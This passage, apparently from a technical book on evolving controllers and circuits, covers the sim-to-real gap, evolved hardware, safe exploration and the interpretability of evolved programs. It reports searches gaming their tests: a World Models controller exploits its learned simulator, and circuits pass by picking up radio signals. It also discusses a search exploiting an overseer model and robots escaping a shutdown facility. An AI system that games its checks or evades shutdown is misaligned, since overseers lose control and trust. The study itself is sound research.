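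Jakobi's second test used vision. A robot with a camera had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square while lamps flashed on and off above it. Modelling that light accurately would have been very hard, so the simulation gave camera pixels a brightness of 14 or 15 if they showed one of the shapes, 0 to 13 if they showed the black wall, and any value if they showed the floor or ceiling. Jakobi reports that these controllers were extremely robust on the real robot. Earlier controllers for the task, evolved on the robot itself, managed about 80% under steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

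If the tank simulator draws a new sensor delay of zero to eight steps for each trial, the fast program lets the tank overflow whenever the delay is six or more. A fixed delay of three steps would be much less useful, because the search could find a program tuned to exactly three.

It is hard to know what to vary. Jakobi admits that the accidental features of a simulator can be hard to spot, and a designer who has never thought about sensor delay will not randomise it. Too much variation may prevent the search from finding a controller that works reliably, but this failure is visible before anyone connects a machine.

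### Neural networks and modules in robot swarms

Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels has run the most direct comparisons of how well different kinds of controller work when moved from simulation to real robots. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared nine methods of evolving neural networks, from a very basic one called EvoStick to several of the most advanced. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, such as gathering on a black patch of floor or carrying imaginary food to a nest. Each run could use up to 200,000 simulations. The researchers then tested the controllers on a swarm of twenty e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 cm across.

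They also included two methods for comparison, a random walk and Chocolate. In the random walk, the robot drives straight on until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount. Chocolate, from the AutoMoDe family of methods, joins together six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards the light, with six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor. It cannot produce a neural network. A person wrote these modules once, without a particular mission in mind, and the search determines how to combine and tune them.

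In simulation, all nine neural methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The differences between the nine also disappeared, so using the simulator to choose the best of them would have gained nothing.

The random walk performed about the same in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably faithful. The large drop appeared only in controllers that a search had optimised against the simulator, as expected from the calculation with 1,000 controllers. Part of the cause was visible in the videos, where simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clumps.

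All the methods used sensor noise and random starting positions, so these two precautions are not enough by themselves. Jakobi's method would also have varied the friction from trial to trial, so this result doesn't refute it.

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its smaller space of possible controllers, which gives the search fewer ways to exploit the simulator. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the smaller space. Chocolate's modules also contain human knowledge about how to drive an e-puck, and a badly written set of modules might have transferred poorly. The networks were also small by ordinary standards. EvoStick's connected 25 inputs directly to two outputs, so it had only 50 weights. Chocolate restricts the kind of behaviour a controller can produce, much as the grammar for the tank forces every program to open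 the valve above 1.8 m.

Feedback can have a similar effect. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues, 2019) compares two nearly identical evolved controllers for a four-legged robot. One moved the legs in a fixed rhythm, and the other sped up or slowed down each leg according to the force on its foot. The fixed rhythm scored very well in simulation but lost much of its performance on the real robot. The controller with feedback scored lower in simulation but kept nearly all of its performance, and after a warm-up period it walked about as fast as the other. A designer who compared only the simulated scores would therefore have chosen the controller that transferred less well to the real robot.

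### A second simulator

*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) uses the term "rank inversion" for cases where one controller outperforms another in simulation but does worse than it in reality. A drop in performance that affected every controller equally would be less of a problem, because the search would still pick the best controller.

They asked whether a different simulator could give warning. They collected 1,021 controllers that had already been run on real e-pucks in seven earlier studies, and reran them all in the simulator used for their design, in a second version with different settings, and in versions with randomly chosen settings. For each pair of controllers from the same study, they checked whether the one that had done better in reality also scored higher in simulation.

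The original simulator was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The second version was right 54% of the time, and a single random version 51%. Using the median of thirty random versions raised the 51% to about 53%. Most of the controllers had only one run on real robots, so some of the rankings treated as correct were partly luck.

Both simulators did better when the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a set of modules. In those cases the second simulator picked the better controller 67% of the time and the original 51%. When both controllers came from the same family, neither simulator reached 50%. A second simulator may therefore help a designer choose between kinds of controller, but it is not much use for choosing among the ten best networks from one run.

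The second simulator was better at detecting that something was wrong. Ligot and Birattari measured the gap between predicted and real performance as a fraction of real performance, and squared it. For evolved networks, the median was almost 26 in the original simulator, equivalent to a prediction about six times the real value, and 1 in the second simulator, equivalent to about twice the real value. For modular controllers, both medians were around 0.1. A sharp drop in score in the second simulator is therefore a reason to distrust the controller, but a controller whose score doesn't drop still needs a test on the machine.

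The natural conclusion would be that the second simulator is simply more accurate and should replace the first. Ligot and Birattari tried this with EvoStick and Chocolate on two missions:

| Method | Loss on real robots, original simulator | Loss on real robots, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

Changing the simulator made no real difference. The second simulator had given better predictions because no search had yet optimised against it. Like a held-out test, it loses its value once its scores influence selection.

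### Predicting which controllers will transfer

The search can also use a few real tests while it runs. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, in which the system builds a model of where the simulator is wrong. It occasionally runs a few controllers on the real machine and measures how far the results differ from the simulation. It then predicts this difference for all the other controllers from a short description of what each one does. The search uses the prediction as a second objective alongside the simulated score.

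For the tank, the description might be the average distance the valve moves per step. Suppose three real tests give these results:

| Valve movement per step | Simulated error minus real error (size) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 m |
| 0.10 | 0.05 m |
| 0.30 | 0.15 m |

The difference between simulated and real error is half the valve movement per step. If a new controller has a simulated error of 0.005 m and moves the valve by 0.20 per step, the predicted difference is 0.10 m, so its real error may be about 0.105 m. If another has a simulated error of 0.025 m and moves the valve by 0.02 per step, the predicted difference is 0.01 m, so its real error should be no more than about 0.035 m. Neither controller dominates the other, so both survive, but the designer now has a reason to prefer the second, which moves the valve less.

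This method needs far fewer real trials than evolving on the machine. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to the walk of a small humanoid robot in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. But the prediction comes from another model, which the search can also exploit. If the real difference depends on something the description leaves out, such as how fast the inflow changes, the search will favour controllers whose difference the model underestimates. The periodic tests therefore have to continue, and some of them will run a bad controller on the machine.

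### The boats in Lisbon

Evolved networks sometimes transfer well to real robots, even outdoors. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) evolved controllers for ten small boats, each 60 cm long and costing about €300. The boats had to travel to a point, spread out, gather, or patrol an area. The simulator represented each boat as a circle whose motion was based on measurements from one real boat, and it left out waves and fluid dynamics. It added noise to the sensors at every step and varied the number of boats, their starting positions, and properties such as maximum motor speed from trial to trial.

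For each task, Duarte and colleagues ran evolution ten times, re-scored the best controllers in 100 new simulations, and picked the top three. They then ran eight boats in a body of water connected to the river Tagus, in winds of 15 to 40 km/h. The boats drifted at 0.2 m per second, twice the speed used in the simulator, and their motors often cut out.

All three controllers for travelling to a point did about as well on the real boats as in simulation. Gathering worked in most cases, although one controller scored higher than in simulation and another scored lower. Only the best controller ran on the patrol task, where the real boats covered more of the area than the simulated ones because some of the real boats were faster.

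The spreading-out behaviour transferred badly from simulation to real boats. Each boat was supposed to end up 20 m from its nearest neighbour, and in simulation all three controllers came within about 1 m of this. On the water, the best was off by 2 m and the other two were considerably worse. The simulated boats had kept their places by moving slowly in tight circles, but the real boats could not turn so tightly.

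Duarte and colleagues' result contrasts with that of the e-pucks even though they used NEAT, the algorithm behind four of the nine methods that failed in Brussels. Contact between robots may explain the difference. The e-puck simulator was wrong about friction, and twenty robots in an arena of 5 m² touch each other constantly. The boats had open water around them, and their fitness function multiplied the score by a safety factor that fell from 1 when the closest pair was 3 m apart to 0.55 at 1.5 m and 0.1 when they touched. The penalty was meant to prevent damage, but it also kept the boats out of situations that the simulator modelled badly. The boats also shared their GPS positions, which are easier to simulate than infrared reflections. No experiment has separated these explanations.

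### Learned simulators

A simulator can also be a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Nobody then has to write down the physics, but the predictions are reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings, and an evolving controller may enter different ones.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to survive as long as possible. The network learned from recordings of 10,000 games of random play. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the learned game. In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting, and if a fireball began to form, it could move in a way that made the fireball fade. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller had access to the internal state of the network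 generating the game, which probably made the tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber dealt with this by adjusting how random the network's predictions were. At a low setting, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. At a higher setting, it survived for 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. At the highest setting they tried, the real score fell to 753, so, as with the Khepera, there could be too much randomness as well as too little. They found the best setting by testing controllers in the real game, which is easy with a video game but would not be with a tank or a robot.

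### What has changed since

More recent work treats the reality gap as an open problem. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) also warns that evolution may exploit features found only in the simulator.

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) follows a cycle. The researchers measure how real robots move and sense, put the measurements into a simple simulator, run their experiments there, and then test on the robots again. When the simulator and the robots disagree, they fix whichever is cheaper to fix. If better hardware would make the robots more predictable, they upgrade the robots, which cost only about $80 each. Otherwise they take more measurements and make the simulator more realistic. For the tank, this might mean buying a faster level sensor instead of modelling the slow one.

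The 1995 finding that simulated noise should match measured noise still looks sound, and so does Jakobi's advice to vary what the simulator gets wrong. But careful measurement and realistic noise have not been enough beyond simple cases. The e-puck simulator had both and still fell short. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey warned that their approach would become less practical as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complicated ways.

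### A procedure for the tank

1. **Vary the simulator between trials.** Change the sensor delay, the valve's capacity, the size of the tank and the amount of noise, over ranges at least as wide as the uncertainty in the measurements. Include a few trials at the extremes.
2. **Re-score the finalists in a second simulator.** It should differ in structure, for example by adding a valve that sticks, and its scores should never feed back into the search. Reject any controller whose score collapses.
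3. **Try about five candidates on the real tank.** Begin with a low water level and a person at a separate drain. Run each candidate several times from the same starting levels, and run the simulator from those levels too.
4. **Compare the rankings, and stop if they have changed.**

The candidates for the third step should include one or two controllers with mediocre simulated scores as well as top scorers, because five controllers with nearly equal scores may change rank by chance alone.

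Five candidates form ten pairs. If the simulator's ranking were worthless, it would still match the ranking from the real tank on nine or more pairs about 4% of the time, and on eight or more about 12% of the time. A match on nine pairs is therefore fairly good evidence that the simulator can rank these controllers, while a match on six is hardly better than chance. Any overflow should end the trial, whatever the rankings.

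When the rankings change, the engineers should find out what the simulator got wrong, correct it or restrict the controllers so that the error no longer matters, and run the search again. They should not just keep the candidate that did best on the real tank, mainly because the search chose all five with a simulator that has proved unreliable. The best of five has probably also been lucky. Hasselmann and colleagues caution that a correction based on one set of controllers may not carry over to others, so the new finalists need their own trials on the real tank.

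## Evolving directly on circuits and robots

Scoring every candidate on the real machine eliminates simulator error. But the tests take place in one room at one temperature, and a candidate can score well by using any physical effect present there, including effects the designer doesn't know about. Bad candidates can also break the machine. Circuits are best for observing these hidden effects because a computer can rebuild a circuit in seconds and a bad one doesn't hurt anyone.

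### Thompson's tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring a computer can change by writing to its memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

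An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock. Thompson allowed the circuit only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what the cells did and how they connected. Random strings were safe to load because the chip's internal connections run in only one direction, so no setting can damage it. The computer loaded each string, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. Fitness was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

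Thompson's fitness function initially gave a small score to circuits that just connected their input to their output, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on these circuits, so Thompson used two calibration constants to reduce their score to zero.

The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800, only some rapid glitches remained. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

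Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the score did not fall. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing the value of one of them severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell received that value. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

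The pruning nearly went wrong because, in one corner of the array, fixing any single cell changed the score too little to measure, but fixing all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to decide which of these cells to keep. Anyone who simplifies an evolved program by deleting one piece at a time and checking the score after each deletion runs the same risk.

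During evolution the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the fast tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, sometimes dropped to 0. When he cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. Without a clock, the circuit could time the waves only by using the chip's physical properties, which change with temperature.

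The circuit did separate the tones on that part of that chip and at those temperatures, so it passed its test without exploiting a flaw in it. When Thompson loaded the best circuit into another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well when Thompson later tried it on a second chip of the same type.

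### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that did not do its task at all. Paul Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, made from ten transistors without the capacitors that normally supply the timing. The transistors sat on a board of electronic switches, and the computer built each candidate circuit by setting the switches.

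Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so at the start of a run selection could not use oscillation to choose between circuits. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. He also gave a bonus for approaching the right frequency, but only above 60 Hz, so that no circuit could earn it with the 50 Hz hum of the mains. The computer took 20 samples of each circuit's output over 2 milliseconds.

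Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on the oscilloscope their signal was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's copper tracks as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand nearby.

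These circuits passed because the score did not depend on where the signal came from, and because the radio signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to look like a steady wave. Layzell had guarded against outside signals from the mains but overlooked the radio signals. Switching off the computers or enclosing the board in a metal box would have exposed the exploit. A longer test probably would have too, since the frequency fluctuated.

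The real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them from the computer made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left some electric charge that the circuit depended on. A fault like this is hard to trace because restarting the circuit seems to fix it. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a component and failed when Layzell disconnected it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

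### Scoring on several chips

After the 1990s, manufacturers stopped publishing the formats of the files that configure their chips, and this kind of experiment largely ceased. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, took it up again on a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, whose format hobbyists had worked out. They evolved a pulse generator with the fitness function

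1/|f − n|

where f is the desired number of pulses per second and n is the number counted in a one-second test. The winner hit the target, but with irregular pulses, which the count did not penalise. Over repeated measurements its frequency was off by up to 100 Hz.

Whitley and colleagues then loaded the winning circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third produced a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. The chips themselves differ much less, since a simple oscillator that the researchers had designed by hand ran on all four at frequencies within 6% of one another. On the original chip, heating the evolved circuit to 62 °C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and after refrigeration at 7 °C it took several minutes to start.

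As a remedy, Thompson had proposed in 1996 to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, hold each chip at a different temperature with a small heat pump, and vary the supply voltage. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly on the others. Since the chips run at the same time, the search would take no longer. By 1998 Thompson had built an apparatus on this principle, called the Evolvatron. Jakobi's minimal simulations use random numbers for the same purpose.

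As with the tank's trials, the worst of the ten scores is a better guide than the average. Thompson also warned that success was not certain, because no apparatus can cover every combination of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages make 1,000 combinations, so testing a single candidate for five seconds in each would take 83 minutes on one test bench.

Some chips should be kept out of the search and used only for testing, though this gives limited assurance. A circuit that fails on one chip in ten will still work on all of ten spare chips 35% of the time, and it takes 29 spare chips to bring that below 5%.

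Faster reconfiguration makes such testing more practical. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeated the tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier attempts on modern chips.

Designers can also forbid circuits from relying on unintended physical effects. Digital design rules give each signal time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything else depends on it, so small differences between chips normally don't affect the result. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) keeps to ordinary logic gates and replaces the evolutionary search with a trained neural network, which repairs a circuit after its settings have been corrupted. The network achieved over 99.99% recovery, even with errors up to five times as extensive as those in its training. Because the gates follow Boolean logic, engineers can still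 try to prove properties of the repaired circuit. Such rules would have kept Thompson from finding the circuit he wanted, one far smaller than a conventional design, but the designer of a tank controller gives up little by following them because the controller doesn't need to save a few dozen cells.

### A safe parent and a dangerous child

Thompson's chip could survive any string of bits, but most machines have settings that damage them. In embodied evolution, the search runs on the machine in the place where it will work, so new controllers act on the world without being tested in simulation first. A safe parent is little assurance that a new controller is safe.

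Take the safe tank controller, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), and let a mutation change the plus sign to a minus:

(0.8 × q) − (h − 1.5)

The child, which differs from its parent in one symbol out of seven, closes the valve as the water rises. Starting from 1.5 m with full inflow, the level climbs by 4 mm in the first step and slightly more in each later step, passing 2 m at step 25. In a simulator this does no harm, because the child gets a poor score and selection discards it, but a real tank would spill water onto the floor before selection could act.

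A better fitness function would not help. Lehman points out that even when the function correctly penalises every kind of damage, a robot may have to break a vase before it can learn from the penalty. Controllers that keep learning after the search has ended pose a similar risk, because an exploration strategy that was harmless in one building may damage the robot in another.

Lehman argues that a search can learn what is unsafe in only three ways. It can use a model of the world accurate enough to predict a catastrophe. It can use labelled examples of everything that causes danger. Or it can learn from experience while an overseer blocks unsafe actions. The first two require extensive knowledge of the task and the last requires a person, so Lehman concludes that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight.

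For the tank, the model is the one-line equation. A computer can use it to reject any valve opening that would take the level past 1.9 m at the next step, but the equation leaves out the slow sensor. The labelled examples might be a list of dangerous combinations, such as a high level with the valve nearly shut, but the list contains only what somebody thought of. The overseer is the person at the drain, who gets tired. Lehman mentions reducing this work by training a second model on the overseer's decisions and letting it do the blocking. As in interactive evolution, the search may exploit that model's errors, and here it would do so on the real machine.

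The argument is persuasive for machines that move among people. It is weaker where the physics is simple, because an engineer can build the necessary knowledge into a guard and then let the search run unattended. This is still human oversight, but it all happens before the run.

### Smaller mutations

Some methods try to keep each child close to its parent. Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley proposed one for neural networks in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2018). Ordinary mutation changes every weight by a similar amount, even though some weights affect the output far more than others.

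Suppose one weight multiplies an input that is usually about 10, and another multiplies an input that is usually about 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the first weight changes the output by 1, but the same change to the second changes it by only 0.01. Safe mutation measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, using inputs the parent has already received, and divides the random change by that sensitivity. The changes become 0.01 and 1, so each shifts the output by 0.1. The calculation needs no new trials, so it puts no extra wear on a machine.

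The method was meant to make large networks easier to evolve, and "safe" here means that the child still behaves much like its parent. This is useful on a robot, where a slightly altered walk is less likely to end in a fall than a completely new one. But the method protects only in situations the parent has encountered. If the parent has never encountered a nearly full tank, the method provides no information about what the child will do with one.

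Even a small change can make a safe program unsafe. The program 0.834 × q never lets the tank's level rise, whatever the inflow. The program 0.8325 × q opens the valve at most 0.0015 less, but it eventually floods the room, even though it passed the 200-step test. Small changes also add up over generations, so every child still needs a check against the limit itself.

### Repertoires prepared in simulation

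Another approach is to do most of the searching in simulation and leave the real robot with a short list of things to try. Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret did this in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). They evolved about 13,000 different gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, rather than looking for a single best one. They classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and kept the fastest of each type.

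When the real robot lost a leg, it tried the gait that the simulation had rated best. If that gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered its estimates for that gait and similar ones, then tried the gait with the highest remaining estimate. A gait that relies heavily on the missing leg will fail, and that one failure rules out hundreds of similar gaits. The robot stopped searching when its measured speed came close to the highest speed still predicted for any other gait. It usually found a workable limp in under two minutes.

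So few trials cause little wear, but the method does nothing to prevent a harmful one. The simulation used an undamaged robot, and a gait that was gentle there may be violent on a robot that has lost one of its six legs. Papaspyros and colleagues addressed this in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016). Their version also predicts whether a behaviour will break a safety limit, and uses that prediction when choosing the next trial.

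A common way to combine the two predictions is to multiply the expected gain in speed by the chance that the trial is safe. A gait with an expected gain of 5 cm per second and a 50% chance of being safe scores 2.5. A gait with an expected gain of 3 cm per second and a 95% chance scores 2.85, so the robot tries that one. On a simulated humanoid that had to crawl after damage, the safety-aware method made fewer unsafe trials than the original and crawled faster within the safe limits. The method does not rule out unsafe trials, so a machine for which a single bad trial is unacceptable needs a firm limit, like the one in the tank's grammar.

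Recent work on engines also keeps the search off the hardware. *Evolution at the Edge* (2025) presents a method for evolving engine controllers in real time, but demonstrates the evolution in simulation and then runs networks trained in simulation on a physical engine.

### Thousands of trials on a four-legged robot

The best record of what evolution does to a real robot comes from the University of Oslo, where researchers built DyRET, a four-legged robot with motors that lengthen and shorten its legs. The search chose leg lengths and gait together and scored each combination for speed and stability. It needed both objectives because robots evolved only for speed end up close to falling, while those evolved only for stability hardly move.

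In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) ran 192 evaluations at each of two battery voltages. Each evaluation took up to a minute, and somebody had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or was about to leave the test area. Long steps at a high rate could have made the robot damage itself, so the researchers capped the speed any candidate could attempt at 10 m per minute.

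They then took five controllers that had evolved at 14.8 volts and ran them at 12 volts, as might happen when a battery runs down. The fastest, which selection for speed alone would have picked, lost the most speed, dropping 38% from 8.96 to 5.59 m per minute, and became less stable. The slowest hardly changed. Nygaard and colleagues suggest choosing one of the more stable gaits for a robot that will face new conditions.

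In a later, larger experiment, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, made ten runs of 256 evaluations each, half on a hard carpet and half on a soft one. At 30 seconds each, the 2,560 evaluations come to about 21 hours. At that rate, Thompson's 250,000 evaluations would have taken 87 days on the robot.

Each run stopped at 256 evaluations partly because every further evaluation raises the probability of damage. If each trial had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, the robot would have a 77% chance of finishing one run intact, but only an 8% chance of finishing all ten intact. An operator could pause, repeat or discard a trial by remote control, and the robot rested whenever a motor went above 60 °C.

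Wear can also distort the search. A candidate that walks on fresh, cool motors may outscore better candidates tested later. The researchers alternated between the two carpets so that gradual wear would affect both equally. Afterwards they confirmed that the first and last runs on each carpet had both contributed to the final set of best robots, which suggests that the machine had not deteriorated much. An engineer evolving a controller on the real tank could rerun one fixed controller every twenty trials and stop the search if its score drifts.

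In *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET*, Nygaard, Nordmoen and colleagues (2019) consider mechanical failures certain during prototyping. Strengthening the part that broke often moved the failure to the next weakest part, and a severe shock could cause several failures in a row. Small fractures and parts that bent only under load were harder to see than large cracks. Once an experiment had started, they could replace a broken part only with a similar one, because a stronger part would have changed the robot they were measuring.

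The Oslo team does not report how many parts broke, which is typical. According to Lehman, researchers rarely consider damage to a robot important enough to publish. The Oslo experiments show that a careful team can complete thousands of trials on a sturdy robot, but the literature does not show how often such searches end in damage.

To avoid some of the risk, the team also proposes evolving an archive of robots on safe indoor surfaces and, on new ground, choosing one that did well on a similar surface. They tested twelve of the evolved robots 20 times on each of four carpets, two of which were new, and found that performance was most similar on carpets of similar hardness. The approach has worked on these carpets, but outdoor ground such as a forest floor is very different.

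### Robots that build robots

DyRET can change its legs but cannot build a copy of itself. In a few experiments, machines have built the candidate robots. In 2015, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robot arm to assemble small walking robots from ready-made blocks, test them, and build the next generation from the best designs. In *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020), Nygaard, Howard and Glette judged that physical evolution of robot bodies had so far taken too much time or human help, or had involved only very simple robots.

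In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues discuss three dangers further in the future: robots could multiply out of control, evolve traits that are bad for people, or come to dominate. Their main proposal is that one central facility should build every new robot, so that people can stop all reproduction by shutting it down. Robots should not carry the means of reproduction in their own bodies, the way animals do.

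A central facility also limits how fast the population can grow. If each robot could build a copy of itself every day, one robot would become 1,024 in ten days. A facility that needs four hours per robot adds 60 in the same time, however many robots already exist. People could also inspect each new robot before releasing it.

Relying on the switch has several problems. Shutting the facility stops new robots from being built but does not stop those already at work, which need their own stop mechanism. The designs are computer files, so anyone with a copy and suitable equipment could start another facility. If some robots found a way to reproduce elsewhere, closing the facility would remove their competitors and leave only the robots that had escaped control, much as Ofria's filter in Avida left only the organisms that evaded it. People may also be slow to press the switch if the robots are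 earning money or doing valuable work. Finally, robot evolution would be most useful in places that people cannot easily reach, such as another planet, where a shutdown signal may arrive too late or not at all.

No robot can yet make its own motors, batteries and chips, so a more basic objection is that these concerns are remote. Eiben and colleagues accept that they may seem far-fetched, but want people to think about them before the technology matures. The proposal is easy to adopt now because existing systems already build their robots in one place from a limited stock of parts. It would be much harder to introduce a rule requiring this once robots could reproduce on their own.

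## Making evolved solutions understandable

When the search is over, somebody has to decide whether the winning program may run a real machine. Test results help, but reading the program sometimes exposes a fault that the tests missed. For example, the program 0.8325 × q passed the 200-step test on the tank, but anyone who reads it can see that it ignores the water level.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

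Before approving a controller, a reviewer should be able to predict its output, identify the inputs that matter, and say when it will fail. The safe tank controller, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), makes all three easy. When the level h is 1.6 m and the inflow q is at half, the output is 0.4 + 0.1, so the valve is half open. Both inputs matter, and each extra 10 cm of water opens the valve by a further tenth of its range.

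The reviewer also needs the tank's equation to find the failures. The level settles where outflow equals inflow, at 1.5 + q/30 m, or about 1.53 m at full inflow. If the sensor reads too low, the level settles higher by the amount of the error, so a sensor that reads more than 47 cm too low will flood the room.

Other kinds of controller do worse, at least at their usual sizes:

| | Predicting an output | Finding the inputs that matter | Saying when it will fail |
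|---|---|---|---|
| Program tree | Easy if the tree is short | Easy once the ineffective code has gone | Often possible, given a model of the machine |
| Neural network | Possible, but takes a lot of arithmetic | Needs measurement, because every input usually feeds every unit | Mostly a matter of testing |
| Evolved analogue circuit | Not possible from the wiring diagram | Temperature and neighbouring parts may matter as well as the input signal | Needs tests under many physical conditions |

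A digital circuit that follows the usual design rules is closer to a program, because a reader can work through its logic gates one at a time.

A controller's size can affect how easy it is to understand more than its type does. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a balanced tree with 128 possible endings, a reader needs only seven questions to find the output for one situation, but has to read all 127 to know everything the tree might do. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both kinds of effort without human readers, using computing time as a stand-in for working out one action and file size as a stand-in for reading the whole controller. Decision trees did better on time, but small neural networks sometimes did better on size.

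### Why readable code can still be opaque

GP researchers often describe their programs as interpretable because they consist of familiar symbols. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) observe that researchers commonly present a few programs and simply claim that people can understand them. They also point out that a neural network counts as a program if the language has commands for adding layers.

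Evolved solutions can be hard to understand because they are long, often due to bloat, or because their inputs have no clear meaning. Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024), in *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, evolved trees that compress small photographs, using the 1,024 pixels as inputs. A reader who finds the input f509 in one of these trees learns little from it without knowing what pixel 509 usually shows.

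Even a tiny program with clear inputs can have hidden consequences. Parent B, 0.8 × q, has three nodes, but a reader can't tell from them that it will flood the room. The reader also has to know that the fully open valve passes 1.2 times the maximum inflow, so the valve must be at least 83% open when the inflow is at its maximum. A reviewer therefore needs a description of the machine as well as the code.

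### Reducing an expression by hand

Simplification removes the parts of a program that a reviewer does not need to read. The following piece comes from a factory scheduling rule that Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) print in *EvoSpeak*:

(min(NPT, W) × (NIQ − NIQ)) + ((NIQ + NIQ) / W)

NIQ is the number of operations waiting at a machine, W is the importance of the job, and NPT is the typical processing time of the job's next operation. The piece has 13 nodes.

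1. NIQ − NIQ is always 0, which leaves (min(NPT, W) × 0) + ((NIQ + NIQ) / W), with 11 nodes.
2. Anything finite multiplied by 0 is 0, which leaves 0 + ((NIQ + NIQ) / W), with seven nodes.
3. Adding 0 changes nothing, which leaves (NIQ + NIQ) / W, with five nodes.
4. NIQ + NIQ is 2 × NIQ, so the result is 2 × NIQ / W. This also has five nodes but is easier to read.

The reduction also answers the reviewer's second question. NPT looked like an influence on this piece but has none.

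These steps hold for all ordinary values, apart from the rounding errors described earlier. Other steps depend on how the system defines its functions. The same rule contains NPT/NPT, which looks like 1. GP systems must return a value when a program divides by zero, and this one returns 1, so replacing NPT/NPT with 1 is exact. The system in Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, adds a millionth to the absolute value of every denominator. There, x/x is slightly less than 1 for most values and 0 when x is 0, so the same replacement would change what the program computes.

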